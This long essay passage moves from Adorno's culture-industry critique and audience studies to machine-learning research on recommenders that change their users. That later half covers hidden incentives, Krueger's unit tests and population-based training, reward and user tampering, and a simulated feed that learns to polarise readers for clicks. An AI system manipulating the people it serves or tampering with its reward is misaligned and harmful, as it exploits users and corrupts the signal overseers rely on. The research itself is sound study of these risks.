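These results support Adorno more than the recovery of the best songs might suggest. A radio station in 1941 could both call a song a hit and keep other songs off the air, which is closer to the restricted version. Van de Rijt planted only about 110 to 150 fake votes in each pair, all at the start, while a publisher can keep plugging a song for as long as the money lasts. A publisher who expects a hit to fade within five months also doesn't need a permanent distortion, and Van de Rijt accepts that people who can manipulate information about popularity may profit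 from a temporary one.

These downloads and votes don't show that anybody's taste changed. Visitors to Music Lab could not try all 48 songs, and van de Rijt suggests that they sampled the popular ones and downloaded what they liked. In that case, the counts changed exposure and behaviour but not preferences. A defender of Adorno could also object that the measure of quality records what appealed to teenagers who had grown up with commercial pop, so when the "best" song recovers, it may be winning by standards that the industry taught them.

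Silva and Silva (2010), in *The Persuasive Impact of Music Critics*, measured liking directly by having 202 students rate a song on a line from −90 to +90. Some had first heard a favourable National Public Radio review of the album, while others had heard the review's musical excerpts with the critic's words replaced by silence or by a report on poison ivy. The review raised the average rating for all four artists tested. For Nine Inch Nails, whose test song was not in the review, the average was about 37 with the critic, 12 with silence and 5 with poison ivy. Praise from an authority can therefore raise reported liking on a first hearing, much as Adorno thought announcers did. But each group had only 12 to 20 students, who rated one song straight after the review, and the effect may have worn off within hours.

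### What viewers do with a programme

Even people who watch what a broadcaster wants them to watch may not take the intended meaning from it. In "Encoding/Decoding" (1973), the British cultural theorist Stuart Hall argued that producers encode a meaning in a programme and viewers decode it, with no guarantee that the two meanings will match. He distinguished three positions a viewer can take. Suppose the news reports that the national interest requires lower wage rises. A viewer in the dominant position accepts the report on its own terms. A viewer in the negotiated position agrees in general but still goes on strike for better pay. A viewer in the oppositional position takes "national interest" to mean the interest of employers.

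In a study published in 1980, David Morley tested this idea by showing episodes of the BBC magazine programme *Nationwide* to 29 small groups and recording their discussions. Bank managers and apprentices mostly accepted the programme's framing of events, shop stewards attacked it, and many black students in further education thought it had nothing to do with them. The apprentices, shop stewards and students had broadly similar class positions, so class alone did not predict the response. However, the groups watched the episodes on their courses, and people may challenge a programme more in a classroom than at home.

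Other researchers studied how people use what they buy. For *Reading the Romance* (1984), Janice Radway interviewed women in a Midwestern town who read many romance novels. Many of them valued the act of reading as much as the stories, because it gave them time off from being wives and mothers. Radway saw this as a private protest, but worried that it might also make an unfair household easier to bear, which is close to Horkheimer and Adorno's claim that amusement helps people cope with work.

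This research seriously weakens the idea that the industry classifies experience for its customers, since people in the same room classified the same programme differently. It does much less to weaken the idea of a loop between supply and demand. A reader who buys romances for an hour's peace still buys the next one, and the publisher sees only the sale. If anything, the publisher misreads that sale and supplies more romances when the customer wanted more time alone.

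Adorno noticed the gap between intention and effect several years before Hall. In "Transparencies on Film" (1966), he remarked that films condemn wild parties but show them at such length that audiences enjoy the parties more than the condemnation. He thought young couples in Europe had learned to kiss openly in the streets from films that presented Parisian loose living as folklore. He concluded that the industry's ideology "contains the antidote to its own lie", and that research on audiences should give priority to this gap. The couples had escaped the official moral, but they had still learned their behavior from films, so the example weakens the case for the industry's control without showing that audiences bring their own wants.

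### Adorno and Lazarsfeld

Adorno's call for audience research is surprising given how badly his own attempt at it had gone. He had worked at the Princeton Radio Research Project for Paul Lazarsfeld, a Viennese sociologist who was developing new ways to survey audiences. According to Joseph Malherek, the project began in the autumn of 1936, when John Marshall of the Rockefeller Foundation approached Hadley Cantril, a professor at Princeton. The foundation's 1937 grant was for studying "what radio means in the lives of the listeners", according to *Radio Research 1942-1943*, one of the project's volumes. An earlier volume, *Radio Research 1941*, lists Adorno as in charge of the music research.

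Lazarsfeld started from listeners and asked who they were, what they heard and whether they liked it. His group had people press buttons on a device called the Program Analyzer to record their likes and dislikes while a programme played. Adorno thought past broadcasts had shaped those reactions, so he wanted to begin with the music and the companies that produced it, then interpret the reactions in that light. In 1938 Lazarsfeld complained to Adorno that he ignored alternatives to his own ideas and seemed not to know how to check a hypothesis. The Rockefeller Foundation later stopped paying for the music study.

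Although Lazarsfeld and Adorno disagreed, Douglas Kellner's *T.W. Adorno and the Dialectics of Mass Culture* points out that Lazarsfeld had ties to Horkheimer's institute and that his research group worked with it on joint projects. In 1941 Lazarsfeld published an essay in the institute's journal that distinguished "administrative" research, which serves a client such as a broadcaster, from "critical" research, which studies how the media affect society, and argued that each could use the other. Adorno's suspicion of the client had some basis, since by 1943 two commercial agencies were using the Program Analyzer on a large scale and students of advertising had taken up the project's case-study methods. But an advertiser's funding does not by itself make the Analyzer's readings inaccurate.

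Adorno was right that a record of likes can't show where they came from, though as Lazarsfeld argued, that is no reason to guess. Random assignment solves part of the problem. The people in Music Lab's eight worlds had similar histories with the radio, so those histories can't explain why the worlds diverged. A researcher who only asks listeners what they like can't rule out those histories in this way.

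### If liking and disliking both count

Lazarsfeld's complaint became a standard objection to the whole thesis, since both contented and discontented audiences seem to count as evidence for it. Adorno goes further in "Free Time", saying that when people feel they are acting freely in their spare time, the forces they want to escape have shaped their will. By that reasoning, no viewer's testimony could be evidence against him.

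A defender of the thesis cannot treat both an audience's enjoyment of a film and its dislike as support, because if one would raise confidence in the thesis, the other must lower it. Suppose a reader gives the thesis a 50 percent chance of being true and thinks an audience is 80 percent likely to enjoy tonight's film. If enjoyment would raise the reader's confidence to 55 percent, dislike must lower it to 30 percent, because the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to equal the original 50.

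Defenders of the thesis can reply that audience reactions are not evidence for or against it, because it is compatible with both enjoyment and boredom. Its support then has to come from elsewhere, such as the way studios choose scripts or the effect of assigning songs at random. This position is consistent, but it weakens the chapter considerably by giving up the argument from contented audiences.

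The opposing view can also be made to fit any evidence. An economist who infers wants from purchases will treat every purchase as expressing a want, even one the buyer regrets. A researcher committed to the active audience can say that viewers who reject a programme are resisting it and that viewers who accept it have freely chosen that interpretation. Hall's scheme avoids this problem only if researchers decide beforehand which responses would count as each position and are willing to report it if most people took the dominant one.

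### A royal wedding

Adorno's thesis did face a test that it could fail, and he described the result himself in "Free Time", a radio lecture that Rocha (2021), in *A crítica do tempo livre em Adorno*, dates to May 1969, a few months before his death. He says that critics of the culture industry tend to assume it completely controls both the conscious and unconscious minds of its public, then reports on a study that had made him doubt this.

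Researchers at the Frankfurt institute had surveyed the German public about the wedding of Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands to Claus von Amsberg, a junior German diplomat. All the mass media covered the wedding, and the illustrated weeklies did so at great length. The researchers expected the public to take it as seriously as the media did. In particular, they expected to find what Adorno calls personalisation, in which people greatly overrate individuals and private relationships compared with the social forces that shape their lives.

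The interviewers asked people for their immediate reactions, then added control questions about the wedding's political significance. Many of those who had eagerly followed it on television turned out to be "thoroughly realistic" and judged its political and social importance critically. Adorno says the original expectations were too simple, and he calls the study a textbook example of how critical theory can learn from empirical research and be corrected by it. He concludes, with some caution, that people accept what the culture industry gives them in their free time "but with a kind of reservation", and perhaps do not quite believe in it.

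The survey is weak evidence. Adorno had only looked over the material briefly, because the institute had postponed the full analysis, and he expressly leaves out the proportion of people who gave realistic answers. The control questions may also have prompted some of those answers, because someone asked about the political importance of a wedding can tell that a sensible adult is supposed to say it has little.

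But in the lecture Adorno concedes that the industry's control is incomplete. In 1963 he had treated people who saw through its products but kept buying them as a further sign of its hold on them. In 1969 he treats similar people as a limit on that hold. He says their real interests are still strong enough to resist total inclusion "within certain limits", and he sees in this a chance of *Mündigkeit*, the maturity to think and decide for oneself. He still fits the result into his theory, by saying that a society full of contradictions could never wholly integrate people's minds.

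He does not concede that the public wanted a televised royal wedding before anyone offered one. The survey measured how seriously people took the event, which is a belief, and the interviewers did not ask what people would rather have watched. The magazines needed readers to buy the wedding issue but did not need them to take the wedding seriously.

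## Systems that score better by changing their users

A social network can come close to testing different posts on each user and keeping whichever ones bring that user back. A magazine publisher in 1966 could count how many copies a royal wedding sold, but could not test covers on each reader in this way. In *Unknowable Manipulators*, Albanie, Shakespeare and Gunter (2017) asked what a program with this ability might learn. They treated choosing posts as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the program works from an estimate of the user's state of mind, and its reward is the network's profit or a stand-in such as time spent on the site.

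They illustrate manipulation with a bar owner who wants to sell more drinks. The owner can ask customers to buy another, put up advertisements showing people enjoying a drink, or hand out free salty snacks. The snacks worry them most because the influence is indirect and only experienced customers understand why the snacks are free. Similarly, a program rewarded for selling energy drinks might learn to keep a tired student awake, and one rewarded for selling dating subscriptions might learn to make people feel left out by their friends.

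The salted snacks are a small example of retroactive need, since the bar creates the thirst that it then relieves. But the customers' tastes have not changed. They always preferred a drink when thirsty, and the thirst will be gone by morning. A preference shift would have to last longer than that. The student and the lonely user are similar cases.

Albanie and colleagues argue that a system can change its users without anyone at the company intending it. A program that Google trained to play an Atari boxing game learned to win by trapping its opponent in a corner, and they expect a powerful enough program to find similar tricks that work on people. They did not test this on a feed, however, and a boxing game has fixed rules and lets a program lose thousands of bouts without consequence.

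The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the idea to a wider public in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In the central passage, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, he argues that the best strategy for a system that maximises clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from another line in the book, in which the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximise its own reward.

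Russell's conclusion does not follow from click maximisation alone, because a system trained only for the next click gains nothing from a user who will be easier to predict next month. His argument only holds if something in the training also rewards later clicks. David Krueger and his co-authors studied when that happens. They presented an early version of their work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift* (Krueger, 2019), at a workshop on 6 May 2019, some months before Russell's book came out, and the full paper followed in 2020.

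Neither Albanie and colleagues nor Krueger and colleagues cite Horkheimer, Adorno or anyone else from the Frankfurt School. The 2017 paper's 66 references range from data-protection law to B. F. Skinner's experiments on animals, while the 2020 paper draws mainly on machine learning and the psychology of fake news. Both cite Eli Pariser's popular book *The Filter Bubble* (2011).

A neighbouring field, which studies predictions that affect what they predict, does credit earlier thinkers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) begin their survey of the field, *Performative Prediction*, with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative forecast of the economy would change the economy. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, also names Morgenstern, along with Herbert Simon and the sociologist Robert Merton. In 1954 Simon showed that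 a published forecast can still come true even if it changes how people vote. For example, if a candidate would win 30 percent of the vote when pollsters predict zero, and each predicted point adds half a point, then a forecast of 60 percent produces a vote of 60 percent.

Merton worked closely with Lazarsfeld at Columbia, so the intellectual ancestry these researchers acknowledge is closer to Lazarsfeld, Adorno's critic, than to Adorno. This answers only the question of influence, because Horkheimer and Adorno could still have anticipated an argument that later researchers developed independently.

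### Who leaves and who changes

Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it learns to predict the same users better or because its users become easier to predict. When the recommender makes its users easier to predict, the change is an auto-induced distributional shift (ADS). The shift can be a covariate shift, which is a change in the mix of users, $P(x)$, or a concept shift, which is a change in a given user's interests, $P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the user who visits and $y$ is what that user clicks.

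Suppose half of a site's users click on a political story 90 percent of the time and the other half click 50 percent of the time. A system that always predicts a click is right 70 percent of the time. Its accuracy rises to 90 percent if the less interested half leave, though nobody's interests have changed. It rises just as much if they stay and become as interested in politics as the other users. The first case is a covariate shift and the second is a concept shift, and only the second could involve a change in preferences.

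As evidence that concept shift happens, Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had seen a fake news story once were more likely to believe it later. Repetition did not increase belief in wildly implausible claims, such as that the world is a perfect cube. They add that interest in such stories presumably rises with belief, but this is a guess, since a person can believe a story and be tired of it.

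ADS can also be good. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes the traffic it observes, and if it works well, many of the crashes it predicts never happen. Krueger and colleagues object to a shift only when it raises the score in a way the designers did not intend. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the wider class of such failures, in which a system meets its objective as written but not the purpose behind it, like a student who gets a good mark by copying someone else's homework.

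Recent industry papers mostly treat shift as something to keep up with. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) points out that recommenders still implicitly assume that past and future interactions come from the same distribution, and lists sales campaigns, media influence and seasons among the reasons they don't. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) uses the same split into $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$. It counts the system's own choices about what to show among the causes of a changed mix, but says only that users' interests evolve.

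A feed can undergo a lasting change even if its users' preferences stay the same. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a temporary campaign that promoted one category of content. If the system had underestimated how much some users liked that category, their responses would correct the estimate, and the feed would keep showing more of it after the campaign ended.

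### Hidden incentives

An incentive can be present without a learner pursuing it, and Krueger and colleagues also distinguish hidden incentives from revealed ones. An incentive is revealed to a learner if, with unlimited capacity and training, the learner would pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. Programmers routinely rely on hidden incentives. For example, a program could get a perfect mark on an exam by memorising the answers, so they hide that incentive by keeping the exam questions out of its training data.

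Myopic training hides the incentive to change users in much the same way, by leaving later engagement out of the reward. Krueger and colleagues often prefer to hide the incentive rather than reward a system for keeping preferences as they are, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument. Such a system would counteract Hayek's poetry lessons as much as an advertisement for skin cream.

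A learner may miss an incentive because it is weak, even if the incentive isn't hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly find the incentive unless it was hidden. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on a single piece of code. Each test could produce a result that counts against the suspicion being tested, and culture critics rarely have anything like that.

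### Two small tests

In the test for supervised learning, a program predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at every step and is scored on its squared error, where lower is better. Both numbers have an average of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1. The variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$ unless the program's last prediction for $y_2$ was above 0.5, in which case $y_1$ is exactly 0 and easy to predict.

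A prediction of $p$ for $y_2$ has an expected squared error of $1+p^2$. Raising $p$ from 0 to just above 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from it at the next step, so it lowers the total whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, a program that always predicts 0 has an expected error of 2 at every step. A program that always predicts just over 0.5 for $y_2$ has an expected error of about 2.25 at the first step and about 1.25 at every later step.

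Ordinary training should not produce this trick, because it adjusts each prediction in the direction that would have reduced the error just made. This pulls the prediction for $y_2$ towards 0 however large $\sigma^2$ is.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a formula that separates the two ways to score well. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, $\theta$ is its possible replacement and $D(\phi)$ is the data that people produce under $\phi$, then the replacement's eventual error is

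$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

They call improvement in the first term learning and improvement in the bracket steering. In the unit test with $\sigma^2=1$, the program that predicts just over 0.5 has a first term of 2.25, which is worse than the honest program's 2. But its bracket is −1, so its total is 1.25. It does worse at the original task but better overall because it has changed the task. Steering requires some power over people, and *Performative Power* (2022) shows that a firm with little such power can't do better than ordinary learning.

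The other unit test is for reinforcement learning. A program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both its current move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point, whatever the previous move was, and raises the next round's score by one point. Constant cooperation scores 0 a round and constant defection scores −1/2. A program that gives the next round more than half the weight of the current one should therefore cooperate, and a fully myopic program, with a discount factor of 0, should defect. A program that mostly cooperates fails the test, even though "cooperate" sounds virtuous, because it accepts a lower score now for a higher one later, just as the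 long-horizon feed accepted shorter viewing times to have a football fan later.

### What the outer loop changed

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second layer of optimisation that works on the learners themselves. They used population-based training, a method for finding good settings automatically. It runs many learners side by side, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The individual learners were still myopic and the measure of success was the same, but now they often failed both tests. They failed more often with larger populations and shorter intervals.

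An outer loop can favour learners that give up immediate reward for more reward later, because it compares learners after many steps. When Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop that maximised the total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation.

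In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round, the copy earns 1/2 because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. The original defector now earns −1/2, the lowest reward of the five, so the outer loop overwrites it and leaves the three cooperators in place. Selection on current reward alone can protect cooperation, because a learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated.

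Q-learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, can fail the test without any outer loop. It keeps a running average of the reward that has followed each action. When the program mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns 1/2, which raises the average for defection. But a run of defections earns −1/2 each time, so that average falls and the program goes back to cooperating. In three of five runs with a discount factor of 0 that Krueger and colleagues plot in the main paper, the program cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time.

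According to the appendix, only 10 of 30 programs learned to cooperate most of the time, and they did so only because the experimenters started them with an artificial memory of a bad defection and with cooperation as the previous move. Without this starting point, the program always learned to defect. The Q-learning result shows that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little idea of how often non-myopic behaviour would arise in practice.

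The outer loop matters more for recommenders because companies already have something like one. Wang and colleagues evaluated their Pinterest recommender with long online experiments that measured engagement and retention. A company that runs several myopic feeds for months and keeps the one with the best retention selects for whatever caused that retention, which could include changes in its users. This selection is much weaker than in the unit tests because a company can compare far fewer versions, far less often.

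Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice in one step therefore leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. In the football example, one program would show the five football clips and another would get the fan. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time. In the Q-learning runs, none of the swapped programs learned to cooperate most of the time.

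Context swapping is a useful control as well as a remedy. Once the non-myopic behaviour no longer benefited the learner that produced it, the behaviour largely disappeared, which is good evidence that the benefit had caused it.

### A simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a more realistic case, a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each time a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. That type of user then becomes more or less loyal to the site, depending on its interest in the top article, and its interest in that article's topic grows slightly. Loyal types visit more often. If a type's interest in what it sees averages 0.5, a hundred visits raise its loyalty score by 1.5. It is then about four and a half times as likely to visit as before, relative to a type whose score has not changed.

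The experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 networks each, both with and without population-based training, which selected the most accurate networks every ten steps. With this training, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The user base typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

Population-based training caused extra shift only when the networks predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly. Below that level, it caused less shift than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners respond to the incentive. But clicks are easy to predict on a site with one type of user, so high accuracy may be a result of the shift as well as a condition for it.

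They stress that the shift is built into this feed. Interest in the top article's topic rises every time, so the simulated readers never get bored, whereas boredom kept Adorno's song publishers looking for new hits. The simulation is therefore no evidence that real news feeds change people. It is meant to show that where a feed does change people, a different training method can increase the effect even if the measure of success stays the same. This result held only when all types of user were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

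Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the site soon have different users, so what works in one may not work in another. They may well be right, but the feed experiment then lacks the control that made the unit tests convincing. Population-based training also produces accurate networks sooner, which might explain the shift more simply. An accurate network shows people more of what they already like, and in the simulation this alone strengthens their loyalty and interest. The extra shift at equal levels of accuracy counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

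### Loops without incentives

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes the simpler explanation more plausible by showing how much a feed can change its users without any learned incentive. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) represents a user's opinion as a number between 0 and 1. A fixed rule, which does not learn or plan ahead, shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Each item moves the user's opinion a set fraction of the way towards the item's value. If the fraction is a tenth, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 will be at about 0.83 and 0.17 after ten items.

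The mix of users can drift just as easily. In another of their examples, a site has 495 users from one group and 505 from another, and the larger group is slightly more interested in its content. The site offers recommendations to 40 percent of the smaller group and 50 percent of the larger. Users who get none leave, and their replacements tend to resemble the existing users. If the site makes this decision for every user once a round, the smaller group's expected share falls from 49.5 to about 47 percent in the first round and keeps falling. In a similar simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a group that began as slightly more than half of the users ended up as 8.9 percent. A large shift in the mix of users therefore does not by itself show that a learner has pursued an incentive.

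*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) modelled online shopping with several kinds of recommender. As the feedback loop went on, purchases became concentrated on items that were already popular, but whether customers came to buy the same things depended on the recommender.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how such a loop can stabilize. A company that keeps retraining a model on data the model helps produce may reach a point where the model is the best one for those data. This is sure to happen if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error function is well behaved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a point to an echo chamber. The company finds no reason in the data to change its model, although a different model might do better once people's behaviour changed in response to it. Horkheimer and Adorno's studio is in a similar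 position when it cites ticket sales as proof of what the public wants.

A company whose system changes its users may also overestimate how well that system will work for new ones. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model's performance on existing users carries over to potential users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users change to fit the predictions while the wider population changes to contradict them, so the model performs well on the company's data but fails on new users.

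In most of these models, users passively absorb whatever the feed shows them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) instead considers users who notice the influence and respond by clicking less. If they cut back gradually, their opinions drift back to where they started. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds friends to the model and finds that recommendations eventually stop affecting such users directly, though any influence that comes through friends remains. These users resemble the sceptical television viewers in Adorno's 1969 lecture. But the result depends on people noticing the change in themselves and caring enough to give up some of what they enjoy.

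Some researchers now use myopia as a safeguard. *MONA* (2025) trains reinforcement-learning agents only on the reward for their next action, so that they don't learn multi-step plans that exploit the reward. An overseer supplies the foresight by approving actions that seem likely to work out well later. The overseer judges this without feedback from actual outcomes, because such feedback could bring the problem back. The unit tests suggest that anyone who relies on myopic training should also avoid choosing among the trained systems by their long-run scores.

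## User tampering: changing a person now for more clicks later

Long-horizon training can give a recommender an incentive to change its users, but showing that a particular system acts on that incentive requires further evidence. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tried to work out what evidence would be needed in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first circulated in 2021. They used causal diagrams to define user tampering, then trained a small recommender that tampered with simulated users.

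### From recommendation to reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans start with two students, Alice and Bob, who have just joined a media platform. The platform has shown both the same three articles about student politics, and both have clicked on all three. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records of the two, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A model that contains only recommendations, records and rewards therefore leaves out the user's interests, which affect the next click.

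The two researchers add these hidden interests to a causal influence diagram, a drawing of which parts of a decision problem can affect which others. Squares are decisions, diamonds are rewards, circles are everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. Here the square is the recommendation, one circle is the record of what the platform has shown and what the user has clicked, and another is the user's interests.

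A recommendation can affect the reward directly, when the user likes the article and clicks on it. It can also change the user's interests, which affect clicks on later articles and so affect later rewards. If $A_x$ is the recommendation at step $x$, $\theta$ the interests, $S$ the record and $R$ the reward, this longer route is

$$A_x \to \theta_{x+1} \to S_{x+2} \to R_{x+1}.$$

Designers want the system to use the direct route. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows why the route through the user's interests matters. It defines a system as having an "instrumental control incentive" over something if the system's decision can change its expected reward through its effect on that thing. It proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a path from the decision to the reward that passes through that thing. In the paper's example, a recommender might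 get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions, because it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on.

The path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Some people's love of gardening, for example, may be so settled that no feed will change it. The diagram rules out the incentive for a fully myopic recommender, whose reward leaves out later clicks.

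### Two definitions

In their first definition, Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" for a recommender if the system can affect the user's hidden interests and would raise its expected reward by doing so. They conclude that this is true of practically all leading recommenders that use reinforcement learning. The diagram shows that all these systems can influence the user, but not that doing so would raise their expected reward. That depends on how people react, which may differ between platforms.

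Under the second definition, a recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its learned policy recommends something different from what a policy trained the same way would recommend in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences. The earlier long-horizon video feed does this, because it shows football clips but would show gardening if the clips could not turn the user into a fan.

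This is a precise version of the charge that a system changes people because it gains by doing so. It compares two policies rather than two versions of a person, so nobody has to know what the user would have wanted without the feed. But nobody can train a real platform's recommender in a world where recommendations don't affect people. Engineers would have to simulate their users with that effect removed, and the result would depend on how accurate the simulation was.

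### Changing the person and changing the score

Some researchers treat this kind of manipulation as a form of reward tampering. A reward function is usually a program that turns information about the world into a number. A system tampers with its reward function by altering the program or the feedback that trains it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable enough system could use the bug to set its own score. They add that social media algorithms already tamper with their reward process if they influence users' emotions to get more likes.

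Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree. A platform's reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click. A system that gets a user to click more often changes the environment in which it earns its points, but leaves the rule alone. They call this "transition tampering", because the user's interests affect how one state of the environment leads to the next. The system would be tampering with the reward function if it rewrote the rule so that each click earned ten points.

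The disagreement is partly about words. If the platform's real aim is to show people useful things, a like is a measurement of usefulness, and a system that changes the user has spoiled the measurement. But the distinction matters a great deal for finding a remedy, because several remedies for reward tampering require that the hidden quantity the system might alter has no effect on the states the system observes. A recommender cannot meet this requirement, because the user's interests affect clicks and the system learns from clicks. If engineers removed clicks from the record, the system could no longer learn which recommendations work.

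Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest a remedy that does not depend on that requirement. They would train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts rather than the user's actual clicks, so changing the user would not increase the reward. The model must predict what the user would click if the recommender had not changed their preferences, so Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose training it on posts offered one at a time. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that a frozen model goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics independently of the feed would still get hardly any political articles. But if engineers updated the model from that person's clicks, the recommender could again increase its reward by changing the person.

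*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a different problem. Engineers commonly train click models on past user data. If people reacted differently to recommended posts, the data would change, and so would the model's predictions and the policy the recommender learns from them. On one plausible reading, the recommender still influences people in a goal-directed way, because its behaviour adapts to how they can be influenced.

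Users' preferences may still change even when a system has no incentive to change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes training a system only on the part of its reward that does not depend on changing the user's preferences. Its example is a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push them into the river. Under this method, the robot plans as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

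Farquhar and colleagues then tried their method on the simulated news feed that Krueger and his co-authors had built. Users' preferences drifted more slowly, and the feed predicted clicks about as accurately as before. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because drift is built into the simulation. Context swapping reduced the drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the learners more accurate.

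### A feed that learns to polarise

The simulated feed in Kasirzadeh and Evans shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns one point per click. It keeps count of how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked, and it has no other information about the user. The simulation has five types of user, who start with these chances of clicking:

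| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Users on the left and right also react against articles from the other side. Each time a left-wing user gets a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies that user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. The chance cannot rise above 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists do not react. The rule is based on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and his colleagues, who found in 2018 that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

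Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the feed with basic Q-learning, which provably converges on the best policy. They didn't use the deep neural network versions that industry prefers, because a deep network might have settled on a harmless policy only after failing to find a more profitable one. They then ran the trained policy 10,000 times with each type of user. With left-wing users, the policy went through three phases.

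1. **Profile.** For about the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed what kind of user it had.
2. **Polarise.** In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked.
3. **Satisfy.** In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often.

With right-wing users, the policy did the reverse. It also went through the same phases with types of user absent from its training, such as one who clicked on half of left-wing articles and 5 percent of the rest.

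Centrists, however, got recommendations that closely matched their original preferences. This is the experiment's best evidence that the feed shows unpopular articles because of their effect on the user, since it stops doing so with the only users it cannot change. It is less likely that the feed shows right-wing articles to gather information about a user, because a left-wing article distinguishes a strong left user from a strong right one equally well, and a user who is probably left-wing is more likely to click on it. A direct test would train the same feed on users who never react, which is the comparison the second definition requires. Kasirzadeh and Evans relied on the pattern of recommendations instead.

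A made-up example, not a simulation result, shows how the detour can increase total clicks. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of right-wing ones. Thirty left-wing articles get 12 clicks on average. If the feed instead starts with seven right-wing articles, those get 0.7 clicks on average, so the remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, must get more than 11.3 for the total to be higher. This happens if the detour raises the user's click rate on left-wing articles above about 49 percent.

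A small effect per article is enough for that. If each right-wing article multiplies the rate by 1.03, seven of them are just enough. If each multiplies it by 1.1, the user's rate reaches the maximum of 75 percent and the session brings in about 18 clicks, 50 percent more than before. A myopic feed would never start the detour, because showing the first right-wing article loses 0.3 of a click.

### What the simulation assumes

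Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising response into their simulated users, and they say that they simplified it. They therefore show only that if seeing the other side's articles makes people click more on their own side's, a learner that plans ahead can discover this and use it. The 10,000 runs per user make the description of the policy very precise, but they add no evidence that real people react this way.

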